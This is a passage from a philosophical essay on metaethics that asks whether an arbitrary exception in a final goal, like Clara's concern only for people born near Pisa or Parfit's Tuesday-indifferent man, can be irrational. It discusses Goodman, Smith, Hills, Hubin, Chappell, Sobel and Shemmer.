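A Humean will deny that there are any such facts. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton repeats the traditional contrast between facts and values, on which two people can hold conflicting values without either being wrong. He uses it to explain why scientists' standards for judging theories should not be called values, since the world determines which standards lead to the truth. But he does not argue against objectivism there, and objectivists would reject the contrast.

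### Goodman's "grue"

How simple a goal seems can also depend on the language used to state it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for scientific theories in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for anything that is either green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then.

Suppose the date in the definition of "grue" is 1 January 2100. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The theories "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the data equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined in 2100 or later.

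"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and a companion word, "bleen", which swaps green and blue in the definition, would need a date to define "green". They would say that a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

Clara could defend her goal in the same way. Suppose her language has the word "torrian" for anyone born within five miles of the tower and "extorrian" for anyone born elsewhere, but no single word for both. She can then state her goal as "save torrians". Her critics have to state theirs as "save torrians and extorrians", which is longer, and she could ask why they have added a second group.

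Computer scientists have a partial answer to this problem. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the program describes. A fixed difference hardly matters for a very long description. Clara's exception takes only about 20 bits, though, and the difference between two languages can easily be larger.

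Norton gives a real example of the same problem. In the years after 1919, Einstein's general theory of relativity was notorious for its difficulty, and the eminent astronomer George Ellery Hale admitted that its complications were beyond him. But a standard textbook published in 1973 described it as simpler than Newton's theory of gravity, because it compared the two in a geometric language that suited Einstein's.

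### Are some words better than others?

The usual reply to Goodman is that only some words pick out real similarities. In Lewis's terms, green is a more natural property than grue. Norton replies that a language suits a subject when people can state the truths about that subject simply in it. People have to study the subject to discover which language that is.

Experience could teach the speakers of Goodman's language that "grue" is a bad word for predictions. In January 2100, they would expect newly mined emeralds to be grue, which by then would mean blue. When the emeralds turned out to be green, the speakers would have a reason to change how they sort colours.

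Clara would never get a surprise like this. She could save torrians all her life, succeed every time, and never observe anything that gave her a reason to drop the word "torrian" from her goal.

Her critics might point out that she needs the word "person" anyway. If she wants to save a torrian with a failing heart, she must know how human hearts work, and they work the same way wherever people were born. A doctor would learn nothing useful by sorting patients into torrians and extorrians. The best language for stating Clara's beliefs therefore has one word for both groups, and stating her goal in that language takes an extra clause about Pisa.

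This shows that her goal is complicated in the language that best suits medicine, but not that she should use that language to decide what to care about. The language that best suits physics has words like "electron" and "charge", and a physicist would need an enormously long description to pick out friendships or jokes in those terms. Nobody thinks this makes it more reasonable to care about electrons than about one's friends.

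An objectivist could instead say that the privileged words for goals are those that pick out what matters, such as "suffering" and "friendship". There would then be a good reason to count Clara's exception as complicated, because birthplace would not be among the things that matter. But he would have to decide what matters before choosing the words, so he could not use the length of her goal as independent evidence against it. Lewis's naturalness doesn't provide that evidence either, since a less natural goal need not be mistaken.

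Even if there are no facts about what is worth wanting, simplicity can still matter to people who care about it. Some people dislike having an arbitrary line in their own goals, just as some mathematicians dislike an ugly proof. If Clara felt this way, a Humean could tell her that two of her desires conflict. She might then decide to help the younger brother, to keep her goal despite its ugliness, or to stop helping people from Pisa.

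## Does rationality push desires towards greater generality?

If the arbitrary line in Clara's goal doesn't bother her, a Humean has no further objection. But Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and "Internal Reasons" (1995) that people who deliberate well try to make their desires more general and more unified, as people who think well do with their beliefs. If he was right, an unexplained exception in a final goal may be a sign of bad reasoning, and a critic could point this out without first deciding which goals are worth having.

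### Fitting desires together

Smith held that people have reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. He took his account of full rationality largely from Williams, as Hubin explains in *Converging on values* (1999). On this account, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. For Williams, deliberation included finding means to an end, imagining outcomes and choosing between conflicting desires. Smith thought this left out the most important part of deliberation, which is trying to fit each desire into a "more coherent and unified desiderative profile and evaluative outlook".

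His model was reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method for testing moral beliefs, which Smith (2025) describes in *The Ethics of Agency*. A person starts with a verdict about one case, looks for a principle that supports it, and checks whether the principle gives the right verdicts in other cases. If it doesn't, she changes the principle or a verdict, whichever she is less sure of.

Someone who applies this method to desires looks for general desires that explain and justify the specific ones. In *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, Hills (2008) gives the examples of a love of cats, which is general, and a fondness for his sister's bearded dragon, which is specific. On Smith's account, a good reasoner would look for a more general desire that covered the fondness for the lizard, and would tend to drop an ad hoc desire that no general desire covered.

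Beliefs may need to fit together because they aim at truth, but it is less obvious why desires should. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that non-cognitivists influenced his view on this. They think that moral judgments express desires, not beliefs, but agree that people should make their moral judgments more general, coherent and unified. If so, the desires they express should become more general and unified too. Smith is not a non-cognitivist, but he accepts this conclusion. He thinks Parfit's criticisms of it in *On What Matters* show at most that some desires are exempt. Clara could claim the same exemption for her preference for people from Pisa, since she has never said that anyone morally ought to share it.

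### The Tuesday man makes a list

Suppose Parfit's Tuesday man tries Smith's method one Sunday evening:

1. He lists the pains he wants to avoid for their own sake. He wants to avoid pain on Monday, Wednesday and every other day of the coming week except Tuesday.
2. He looks for a general desire that would explain and justify the desires on his list. A desire to avoid pain on any future day would do.
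3. He notices that this desire also covers Tuesday, and asks whether anything could justify an exception. Pain on Tuesday will feel just as bad, and it will still be his. He can't think of anything else that might matter.
4. He adopts the general desire and drops the exception, so he now wants to avoid pain on Tuesday as well.

A stubborn man would stop at the third step. A desire to avoid pain on any future day except a Tuesday already unifies everything on his list, just as Clara's goal unifies her concerns. He has to reject this desire only if he accepts that the day of the week is irrelevant, and the search for unity does not show that it is.

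The method could still help someone who would accept the claim but has never compared his own attitudes. For example, a man might give money after an earthquake he sees on television but nothing after an equally bad one he reads about. If somebody points this out, he may well decide to treat the two alike. The method can't help the Tuesday man or Clara in this way, because they already know exactly where their concern stops.

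### Adding a desire or deleting one

Even if the Tuesday man agrees that Tuesdays are no different, he could make his desires uniform by ceasing to care about pain on any day. Clara could likewise stop caring about people from Pisa. Smith's method needs to favour adding the missing concern over removing the existing one.

One possible rule is to change as few attitudes as one can. The Tuesday man would change his attitude to one day of the week by starting to care about Tuesdays, and to six by ceasing to care about the other days, so the rule favours adding a concern. But it favours deleting one in Clara's case, because her circle contains a tiny fraction of the world's people. She would change fewer attitudes by ceasing to care about Pisa than by starting to care about everyone else, and the same goes for Parfit's altruist and his neighbours.

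Smith's interest in justification suggests a better answer. If Clara wonders what could justify her desire to save the elder brother, a desire to save everyone would justify it, while losing interest in him would only remove the desire that needed justifying. Smith expected people to discard a desire when nothing more general could accommodate it, but a concern for human life easily accommodates Clara's.

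This answer assumes that her desire to save the elder brother deserves more trust than her indifference to the younger. That is reasonable if she thinks the elder brother's life is worth saving, but harder to justify if she merely finds that she wants to save him. Hubin remarks that coherence seems more clearly a virtue in judgments about what is desirable than in desires. But Smith could not simply begin with such judgments, because on his theory what is desirable depends on what people would want after deliberating well.

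### From friends to strangers

Chappell used Smith's idea in an essay called *Why Be Moral?* (2005) to argue with an amoralist, someone who sees no reason to care about morality. Chappell took the moral point of view to be a universal concern for human well-being, and argued as follows:

1. The amoralist would live better if he cared about at least some people for their own sake, because otherwise he would miss out on real love and friendship.
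2. Once he cares about himself and his friends in this way, it is arbitrary to care about nobody else.
3. A general desire for human well-being would make his desires more unified, and would help to explain and justify his concern for himself and his friends.
4. So even the amoralist has reason to care about morality.

Chappell did not think an appeal to self-interest was enough to show that every amoralist is irrational. He cited Kai Nielsen's example of a man who forms deep friendships within his own elite class and exploits poorer people without guilt. This man may be serving his own interests very well, so calling him irrational requires the argument from coherence.

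The amoralist could object that he has a good explanation for why his concern is limited. He came to care about his friends because friendship would improve his life, and caring about millions of strangers would not improve it in the same way. Chappell could answer that the amoralist began to care because of the benefit but no longer cares for that reason. A man who loves his friends only for the benefit does not have the kind of friendship that, according to the first step, would improve his life.

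The third step is weaker. Suppose the amoralist would drive all night to fetch a friend from hospital but would not cross the road to help a stranger. A general desire for human well-being would justify helping the stranger just as much as the friend, so it does not explain why the friend is special to him. A desire to look after the people he shares his life with explains that better, and a shared life seems a much more relevant difference than being born on one side of a line.

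Chappell needs to show only that it is arbitrary to care about friends and not at all about strangers, not that the amoralist must care equally about everyone. This seems plausible if the amoralist values his friends partly because they can be happy or miserable, since strangers can be too. But if he values only what he and his friends have done together, he can consistently ignore strangers.

### Must a rational person generalise?

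Hills argues that rational people can leave their desires unsystematic. He first distinguishes unity from consistency. If two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, but conflicting desires need not involve any mistake. He imagines a man with five dollars who wants to give five dollars to each of two charities. The man has to choose, but he would not be more rational if he stopped wanting to help the charity he turned down.

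Hills then asks whether reason requires people to bring specific desires under general ones. He imagines liking greyhounds for their strength, poodles for their elegance and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. He might go on to like dogs in general, including Scottish terriers, which he has never met, but he does not think he has to. He compares this to Europeans who had seen only white swans and wrongly inferred that all swans were white. Hills thinks it would be odd to say that rationality required this inference. He concludes that an ad hoc desire can be rational if the person who has it has some way of settling conflicts with other desires.

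The swan example is unconvincing because a belief can be reasonable even if it is false. Someone who had seen thousands of white swans and still had no idea what colour to expect next would have been using the evidence poorly.

The dog example illustrates Hills's point better. Before he meets a Scottish terrier, his liking for other dogs is some evidence that he will like it. If he then feels nothing for it, the prediction was wrong, and his feelings about poodles do not show that he ought to feel differently.

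In a similar example from Hubin, a woman wants strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. Her desires would be tidier if she wanted all three kinds of berry and neither citrus fruit, but Hubin asks what error she is making, and there does not seem to be one.

According to Chappell, in a discussion below *Why Be Moral?*, Smith considered a case like this and replied that wanting coffee ice cream does not commit anyone to wanting every flavour. Chappell explains that a person is incoherent if she admits that she would enjoy another food just as much, still does not want it, and can give no further reason. The Tuesday man seems to fail this test, because he admits that pain on a Tuesday will be just as bad. But anyone who applies the test to him assumes that the date cannot be the further reason.

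### Would all rational people want the same things?

Smith wanted to show that moral reasons apply to everyone. Generality and unity were not enough for this, because two people can have equally unified desires for completely different things. He therefore added that rational desires must not be arbitrary, and he explained this as convergence, meaning that all fully rational beings would end up with the same desires. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, quotes Smith's claim that "arbitrariness, as such, always undermines normativity". Smith meant that nothing can give people a reason if it depends only on what they happen to want.

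This objection is different from the one about Clara's circle. Suppose that everyone alive wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. Their desire would make no odd distinction, but Smith explains that it would still be arbitrary in his sense, because other possible people might have wanted something different. So for a desire not to be arbitrary, he needed every possible rational being to share it.

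In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) examines what rational agents would have to agree about for their desires to converge. They would not all have to like the same drinks. Smith preferred beer to wine, but he could agree that someone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Smith treated each person's preference as part of their circumstances, and asked what everyone would want for themselves if they were in those circumstances.

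Sobel points out that some preferences do not work like this. He takes an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard opposed cruelty, and he did not want to be cruel even if he came to enjoy the idea. He called spinach a matter of taste and opposition to cruelty an ideal. Smith's kind of convergence would require rational beings to agree about which preferences are only tastes and to share the same ideals.

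If Clara's concern for people from Pisa is a taste, everyone could agree that she should act on it as long as she has it, and their agreement would not discredit her goal. If it is an ideal, she wants to go on saving Pisans even if she stops caring about them, and her ideal is irrational unless all other rational beings would share it. Smith's test therefore seems to give different results for the same group of people, depending on whether her concern for them is a taste or an ideal.

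Hubin doubts that rational beings would agree about very much. He allows that two people who care only about their friends might find no relevant difference between friends and strangers, and both come to care about everyone. But he sees no reason why someone who wants other people to flourish should ever agree with someone who wants them to suffer, however carefully both deliberate.

Deliberation might even push people further apart. In Hubin's example, two people begin with slightly different views about how steeply income tax should rise with income. As they learn more and make their desires more unified, one might come to want a radically equal society and the other a laissez-faire one. Hubin also thinks that one person could often reach either of two equally unified sets of desires without making a mistake, much as scientists can fit several theories to the same observations. Clara's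 choice between caring about everyone and caring about no one may be an example.

Smith was more hopeful because people have often settled moral disagreements by argument. Sobel replies that much of this agreement arose among people who already shared a moral vocabulary, or relied on religious authority, bad reasoning or the weakness of those who might have objected. History would support Smith only if it included cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

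Smith also claimed that without convergence there would be no reasons for action at all. Sobel finds this very hard to believe. It would mean he had no reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream he likes over one that disgusts him, merely because other rational beings had ended up with different desires. He thinks a preference can give him a reason even if he could have been rational without it. Humeans generally agree, so Smith could not refute them just by calling such preferences arbitrary.

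Strandberg thinks Smith's approach has an advantage because it might explain reasons through coherence, instead of treating them as basic and saying little more about them. But he doubts that Smith has clearly shown moral judgments to be both practical and objective. Smith counted them as practical because a rational person who judges an act right will be motivated to do it, and as objective because they concern facts that do not depend on what she happens to want.

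Smith argued that beliefs about what we would want if we were fully rational are practical. He compared two people who both believe they would want to do something if they were fully rational, but only one of whom wants to do it. Smith said that this person has the more coherent mind, even if the belief is false. Clara could be coherent in the same way. She might believe that a fully rational version of herself would save only people from Pisa, and have desires that match. Showing that her belief is false requires convergence, or something else that applies to everyone.

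### Why Smith changed his mind

Smith now thinks that his argument for convergence failed. To explain why, he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both try to bring all their beliefs and desires into reflective equilibrium, and each considers the other's premises carefully before rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who wants whatever is best for everyone overall, while Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who wants people to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

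Smith cannot tell whether either of them is an ideal reasoner without saying whose premises are credible. He cannot define credible premises as the ones that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because he explained that truth in terms of what ideal reasoners would want. In *The Moral Problem* he suggested that people who go wrong are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not say what counts as groupthink or arrogance without assuming which conclusions are right.

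### What an ideal agent would want

Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. He borrows from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success. A good toaster, for instance, browns bread evenly without burning it. An agent is something that can find out about the world and satisfy its desires, so some agents are better than others at being agents. Smith argues from there to a conclusion about what everyone has reason to do:

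1. An ideal agent is as good as possible at finding things out and satisfying her desires, and this is not a matter of luck. She would still succeed if things had been somewhat different. Smith calls this robustness.
2. What she can do today depends on what she did before. If she merely happened not to want to deceive or obstruct her later self, her success today is partly luck. So an ideal agent must want to keep her abilities and not to interfere with her later use of them.
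3. She also depends on other people, who could deceive her, get in her way or fail to help her develop her abilities. Her success is robust only if they are ideal agents too, and all of them want everyone to have these abilities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
4. People have reason to do what their ideal selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. So everyone has a reason to help others have these abilities and a reason not to interfere, whatever else they want. Beyond that, people have reason to do whatever they like.

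Ideal agents also need self-control, in case they lose one of these desires. Smith's example is a man who pinches himself whenever he is about to act against his own judgment. The pain makes him want most strongly to do what he thinks he should.

In 2024, Smith argued that this account is better than the Humean one because it makes an ideal agent's success more robust without adding anything mysterious, but he left open whether an even better one exists. In 2025, he claimed that the Humean account contradicts itself. Humeans say that an ideal agent can want anything, but Smith thinks their account also requires an ideal agent's success to be robust, and that such an agent must want certain things.

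The argument is also a reply to Parfit. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith reports that Parfit distinguished procedural rationality, which concerns how people choose, from substantive rationality, which concerns what they choose. Parfit thought that people could be procedurally rational whatever they cared about, "except perhaps for the few desires without which we could not even be agents". Smith answers that a theory can begin with only structural requirements and still imply that people must have certain desires. In this version of his argument, he points out that desires can distort people's reasoning, as in wishful thinking, and suggests that some desires are rationally required because they prevent this.

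A standard for agents does not obviously give anyone a reason. In the same paper, Smith says that lying to a security guard may be a good next move for a burglar, but it doesn't follow that the burglar has any reason to want to lie. Clara could say the same about being a good agent. However, a burglar can give up burglary, whereas Clara cannot decide what to do without being an agent. A Humean who criticises people for false beliefs and badly chosen means also seems to rely on a standard of this kind.

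The step from oneself to other people is more doubtful. Clara's success is more secure if other people want to help her, but her desire to help the younger brother makes his success more secure, not hers. Smith answers that an agent can be ideal only in the company of other ideal agents. Since the same standard applies to all of them, each must have the desires that protect the rest. A Humean might accept that this describes an ideal community and still doubt that a person who lacks one of those desires is a worse agent.

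### Clara and the Tuesday man again

If Smith's new argument succeeds, Clara has a reason to help the younger brother whether or not she cares about him. He will lose all his abilities if he dies, and lending him her phone would be almost no trouble for her. It is less clear whether she should sell her car for him. Smith thinks people should balance helping others, not interfering with them and living as they choose in the way that most resembles a world of ideal agents, but he admits this comparison is vague.

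However, Clara's fault would be that she lacks a general concern for other agents, not that she draws a line around Pisa. A woman who cared about nobody would lack the same concern but draw no line. And if Clara acquired this concern, she could perhaps keep a special fondness for people from Pisa as part of the life she has chosen. Smith now says he was wrong to insist that such non-moral reasons must not be arbitrary, because people can choose how to live only if their desires are arbitrary in this way. He still requires an ideal agent's desires to be suitably general and unified, so he might ask why her fondness stops at five miles. He would then face Hills's and Hubin's objections again.

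The Tuesday man interferes with his later self when he arranges to be in agony, since extreme agony can leave a person unable to act at all. This would be a mistake even if he remained glad of his choice throughout the week. But Smith points out that pain comes in degrees, and that the faintest pains do not interfere with anything. Suppose the Tuesday man chooses a very faint headache on Tuesday over an even fainter one on Wednesday. He can still do everything he wanted to do on both days, so he is not interfering with himself. Parfit would still say that he has preferred the worse of two pains for no reason.

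## Can a goal be arbitrary if no goal has a deeper reason?

Parfit complained that the Tuesday man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. Hubin replies in *Irrational Desires* that nobody can give a reason for a final goal. People who want to avoid pain every day are then in the same position as the man who makes an exception for Tuesdays.

### Hubin's question

Hubin asks whether a basic desire can be "rationally impotent", meaning that it gives the person who has it no reason at all to act on it. He leaves out desires that nobody could satisfy, such as wanting to prove a theorem that has no proof, because no action would be a means to satisfying them. He also ignores any trouble a desire causes for the person's other aims.

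He answers that a basic desire always gives some reason, but he leaves open whether some basic desires are irrational in a way that weakens the reasons they give. Parfit thought mildly irrational desires do give weaker reasons, so the two could agree about many odd desires. They disagree about whether a desire could be so irrational that it gives no reason at all.

The reasons Hubin has in mind are the kind a good adviser would point out. Suppose the adviser's friend wants only to make money on the stock market and is about to buy shares in Megamotors, which the adviser knows will crash. He would tell her not to buy. His advice corrects her beliefs but takes her aim as given. Such an adviser would warn Clara if the elder brother's birth certificate turned out to be wrong and he had been born seven miles from the tower, but would not tell her that five miles is the wrong distance.

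### Arbitrary from whose point of view?

Hubin's answer to Parfit goes roughly as follows:

1. A distinction is arbitrary only from some point of view. From the Tuesday man's own point of view, the day of the week matters a great deal.
2. Parfit must therefore condemn the man from some other point of view. But this shows that the man is irrational only if reason requires him to adopt it. A general may think it arbitrary to prefer one of two equally defensible hills, but a walker who likes the view from one of them need not care.
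3. Even if the distinction were arbitrary from everyone else's point of view, reason might not require anyone to adopt any of them.
4. Parfit might say that his own standard is the right one because it is not arbitrary. He would then have to say by what standard it is not arbitrary, and the same question would arise again.

Hubin accepts that things can be desirable in themselves by moral, aesthetic or even military standards. But it is easy to invent a standard that rejects any given set of desires, and another that approves of it, as long as the desires are consistent.

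The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a standard that might seem neutral because it relies on facts. He held that a desire is irrational if it would disappear once the person had repeatedly and vividly imagined the relevant facts. Hubin objects that a man might lose his desire for tripe after a vivid account of where it comes from, but that this may only show he is squeamish and gives the man no reason to order something else if he wants tripe now.

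Hubin also points out that Parfit began by asking whether a desire could be irrational, but then discussed patterns of concern. The man wants to avoid pain on Monday, on Wednesday and so on, and each of these desires is ordinary. Only the whole set looks strange, because one desire is missing. So even if Parfit is right about the pattern, he has not shown that any single desire is irrational, as the Critical Theory also allows. Hubin does not rely on this point, because he assumes that a Humean will want to defend patterns of concern as well.

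*Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (Sobel 2011) quotes a later passage in which Parfit in effect accepted part of Hubin's argument. Replying to Smith, who had called the Tuesday man's preference arbitrary, Parfit said that a preference is arbitrary only if no facts about the two things being compared give a reason for it. Anyone who calls the man arbitrary must therefore claim that an ordeal's date gives him no reason to care less about it. To avoid calling everyone else's preference for less pain arbitrary too, they must also claim that an ordeal's being less painful does give a reason to prefer it. Parfit thought that only objectivists could make these claims. He and Hubin therefore agree that calling a preference arbitrary presupposes a standard, but disagree about whether any such standard applies to everyone.

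### A demand that nobody can meet

The Tuesday man cannot say why he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. But suppose he did give a reason, such as that Tuesdays are special in some way. Hubin points out that the man's indifference would then depend on this belief and on a wish to be indifferent to his fate on special days, so it would no longer be basic. Any reason he gave would only raise the same question about another desire.

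The same is true of someone who wants to avoid pain every day. A biologist could explain what causes humans to have this desire, but that wouldn't justify it. Hubin therefore challenges Parfit's followers to find a sense of "reason" in which they can give a reason for their own basic desires but the Tuesday man cannot give one for his.

Hubin admits that the Humean view could be false even if all the arguments he discusses fail. He assigns his opponents a "burden of introduction", not the burden of proof. Because the Humean view is plausible to begin with, they must first produce a theory that explains how a basic desire could be irrational. Philosophers can then judge the two views without favouring either. Objectivists have probably met this burden, since Parfit's later account of object-given reasons is such a theory.

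Hubin also suggests that if some things really are worth wanting, a person who wants the wrong things may be mistaken without being irrational, just as a person with misleading evidence can reasonably believe something false. But this doesn't help the Tuesday man much, because nothing has misled him. Hubin also concedes that the point may be only verbal.

### Scarlet and the saucer of mud

In 1971, the philosopher Richard Norman discussed Anscombe's example of a person who wants a saucer of mud for no further purpose. He argued that this desire is unintelligible unless the person can say what is desirable about having the mud, such as its smell. He added that the smell would then be the reason to get the mud, and her wanting it would add nothing. If he was right, no desire gives a reason by itself.

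Hubin calls the person Scarlet, and thinks that people may find her desire unintelligible for several different reasons:

- **They may not know exactly what she wants.** If she thinks that owning mud is an honour, she wants to own some. If she thinks that holding it protects her from poltergeists, a borrowed saucer will do. Asking what the mud is for is one way to find out, but she could also just explain that she wants to have it with her always.
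- **They may not know how she came to want it.** But people can understand a belief without knowing how the believer came to hold it.
- **They may be unable to sympathize.** Hubin thinks that what they fail to understand in this case is Scarlet, not her desire.
- **They may mean that she has no further reason.** This is true, but it is also true of the desire to avoid pain.

Norman's conclusion does not follow in any of these cases. A neighbour may have no idea why anyone would want to hold a saucer of mud, but still see why a woman who wants to hold one would pick it up.

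Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, traces much of the puzzle to grammar. Someone who says "I want a fish" in a restaurant wants to eat one, and someone who says it on a river bank with a rod in his hand wants to catch one. People can tell which he means because they know what humans usually want. They can't do this with mud, so the speaker has to say what he wants to happen with it. If he says he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, everyone will understand him, and they may think him weird because they do.

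Lenman also discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who wants to turn on every radio he sees, though not to hear anything. Quinn thought an urge like this could not make sense of what the man does, because he sees nothing good in it. Lenman replies that we should not look for reasons in a single urge. A more ordinary man turns on the radio because he expects to enjoy the music. He also knows that he may regret a joyless life, and that other people tend not to like joyless company. Lenman thinks reasons emerge from stable patterns of desires like these. A creature that only ever wanted to keep eating plankton would probably never form the idea of a reason.

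Lenman's view may be less favorable to Scarlet than Hubin's, at least if nothing else she cares about is connected with mud. But it does not obviously count against the steady Tuesday man. He has as many desires as anyone else, they are just as stable, and his indifference to Tuesdays is part of their pattern. He may save up for his treatment, compare surgeons and look forward to a painless Wednesday.

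### Can a desire held for no reason give one?

Parfit also turned the lack of deeper reasons into an objection. In *On What Matters*, he argued that every chain of desires must begin with one that the person has no desire-based reason to have. He thought that such a desire could not give anyone a reason, and concluded that subjective theories are "built on sand". Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, sets out a fuller version by Jonathan Dancy:

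1. A desire cannot give anyone a reason to keep that same desire.
2. A desire that gives no reason to keep it gives no reason to act on it either.
3. So no desire gives anyone a reason to act on it.

Shemmer accepts the second step. Suppose that wanting to play chess gave a man a reason to play but no reason to keep wanting to. If he could drop the desire at will, he could do so without being irrational, and his reason to play would disappear too. Shemmer finds this absurd, because he thinks it is irrational to wish away a reason when nothing counts against it.

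Shemmer therefore rejects the first step. In his view, a desire that gives a person a reason to act also gives her a reason to keep it, but only if she endorses the desire. She endorses it if she has a policy of treating it as a reason, follows that policy, and has no conflicting policy. Shemmer compares such a desire to a new member voted into a community, who can then help to keep herself in at the next vote.

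Parfit thought it clearly false that a desire to be in pain could give anyone a reason to stay in pain. Shemmer answers that most people have a policy of not acting on such desires, so the desire would give them no reason. Their intuitions may be a poor guide to the reasons of someone without that policy. By the same argument, if the steady Tuesday man endorses his pattern of concern, he seems to have a reason to stay as he is. Many objectivists would take this conclusion as evidence that the argument is mistaken.

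A Humean may not need to go this far, because the second step of the argument is doubtful. If a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch, she has a reason to turn up, but she can ask the friend to release her from the promise without being irrational. Some reasons depend on things that people are free to end, and desires may be among those things.

Sobel has a shorter answer to the charge that Humean theories are built on sand. Parfit thought that nobody has a reason to like the feeling of a cold shower, but that liking it gives a person a reason to take one. So Parfit could not consistently hold that an attitude gives reasons only if there is a reason to have it. He needed to explain why likings can give reasons and desires cannot.

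### What pain is like

Objectivists can answer Hubin's challenge by saying that the reason to avoid pain is what it is like. Chappell says that pain matters because of how it feels, and that its timing does not change how it feels.

A basic desire cannot be justified by serving some other desire, but something about its object might still justify it. If someone asks a woman why she wants to avoid agony, she can describe what agony is like. Scarlet can describe the mud in detail, but nothing she mentions would justify her desire in the same way, and the Tuesday man can find nothing in the calendar that would justify his. If this is right, some basic desires are better justified than others, even though none of them rests on a further desire.

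A Humean may suspect that "how it feels" means only that people dislike it. Objectivists disagree with each other about this. Rachels (1998) says in *Hedonic Value* that pains are unpleasant in themselves, not because of the sufferer's attitude to them, and that a severe pain gives the sufferer evidence that it is bad. Parfit thought that a sensation is painful only if the person dislikes it. His view is easier for a Humean to adapt, because disliking a sensation is a lot like wanting it to stop.

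### Sobel's reply to the Agony Argument

Sobel agrees with Parfit that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, but he thinks that a Humean can explain it.

Sobel starts with the person's attitude during the agony. Parfit denied that disliking a sensation is a kind of desire, partly because people can dislike only sensations they are having now but can also want to avoid future pain. Sobel replies that disliking a sensation may be a different kind of desire from wanting not to be in pain. It would also be the kind a Humean should trust most, because nobody is better informed about a sensation than the person having it.

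Sobel then needs to explain why a future dislike matters now. He proposed the principle Chappell discusses, that a person's future reasons also count now. Parfit stipulated that subjective theories could appeal only to present desires. Sobel sees no need to accept this restriction, because under his principle, people have reason to serve their own concerns over time, whatever those turn out to be. By contrast, a rule that everyone must help people in distress would apply even to someone whose concerns it did not serve.

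Sobel can also accept that the Tuesday man has a reason to want to avoid the agony, not only a reason to act. The man will hate the agony when it comes. This is a fact about the agony, and it could give him a reason now to want to avoid it. If Parfit's followers insist that this is no longer subjectivism, Sobel advises subjectivists to give up the label and keep the view, on which all reasons still come from concerns that people have no reason to have.

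If Sobel is right, a Humean may be able to criticise even the "pure" Tuesday man in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, without claiming that the day of the week is irrelevant. His pains feel the same every day, so he must dislike the sensation as much on Tuesday as on any other day, although he does not care that he is having it. If dislikes give reasons, he has a strong reason on Tuesday to end the agony, and so a reason on Monday to choose the milder pain on Wednesday. The Humean could not criticise Clara in the same way, because although the younger brother's suffering gives him a reason to want help, on Sobel's view it gives Clara a reason only if it matters to her.

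This limit needs defending. Thomas Nagel suggested that if people must consider what they will care about later, even if they don't care about it now, it may be hard to explain why they need not consider what other people care about. Sobel answers that a person exists over time, so her future concerns are her own, unlike other people's.

Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, is also a Humean but finds this unconvincing. A woman's birthday in ten years will be hers, but that doesn't give her a reason to celebrate it today. Suppose she will one day lose all her intellectual interests and care only about getting rich. Shemmer doubts that she must start working towards that fortune now if it doesn't attract her. He thinks that future concerns only sometimes give people reasons in the present, and that Sobel's defence of the principle is circular. Saying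 that the principle serves all her concerns assumes that her future concerns should count now, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Past desires create another difficulty. A boy may want to drive a fire engine when he is 50, but by then he may have no reason to do it. Sobel suggests that perhaps only desires about the present moment give reasons, which would exclude the boy's desire about the distant future. Shemmer objects that this would also exclude someone's wish to go dancing tonight.

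Chappell's complaint that such theories give equally strong desires the same standing, whatever they are for, applies to Sobel's view too. Chappell also asks why anyone would have a reason to pursue something they had no reason to want. He thinks that instructions of the form "if you want this, do that" only pass on the value of the end to the means. If nothing is worth wanting, there is no value to pass on, and the instructions are like an irrigation system with no water. A Humean will answer that desires give ends their value, and Chappell will deny that desires can do this alone.

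### The comparison with belief

Many people who doubt that there are facts about what is worth wanting still have firm views about what people should believe. Chappell raised this point with a sceptical reader of his blog, who thought no preference is objectively better than any other. The reader suggested that creatures with a different evolutionary history might be as sure that misery is better than happiness as humans are of the opposite.

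Chappell asks whether people ought to regard simpler hypotheses as more likely to be true. A reader who says yes already accepts a norm that does not depend on what anyone wants, and would have to assume little more to accept that some things are worth wanting.

The reader replied that "simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true" is an assumption, not a claim about what anyone ought to do. Without it, nobody could choose between the endless explanations that fit the same facts. The reader admitted having no justification for the assumption, and described a friend who rejected even logic and couldn't be refuted by any argument. But the reader argued that assumptions about the world help people build planes, while it is possible to live perfectly well without assuming that any values are objective. Each objective value would also be another assumption.

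This reply is consistent, but it makes Bruno hard to criticise for his untested exception near Pisa. If Anna says only that she assumes simpler theories are more likely, Bruno can say that he assumes something else. Most people would want to add that he is being unreasonable, which is a claim about how he ought to reason. If the reader refuses to make that claim, Bruno's theory and Clara's goal are both just different from other people's, and the reader cannot say that arbitrary exceptions are irrational in theories but not in goals.

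A Humean might say instead that Bruno ought to prefer simpler theories because he wants to know the truth about the alloy. She would still have to assume that simpler theories are a good guide to the truth. She would also have to say that if Bruno stopped caring whether his beliefs about Pisa were true, he would no longer have this reason to change them.

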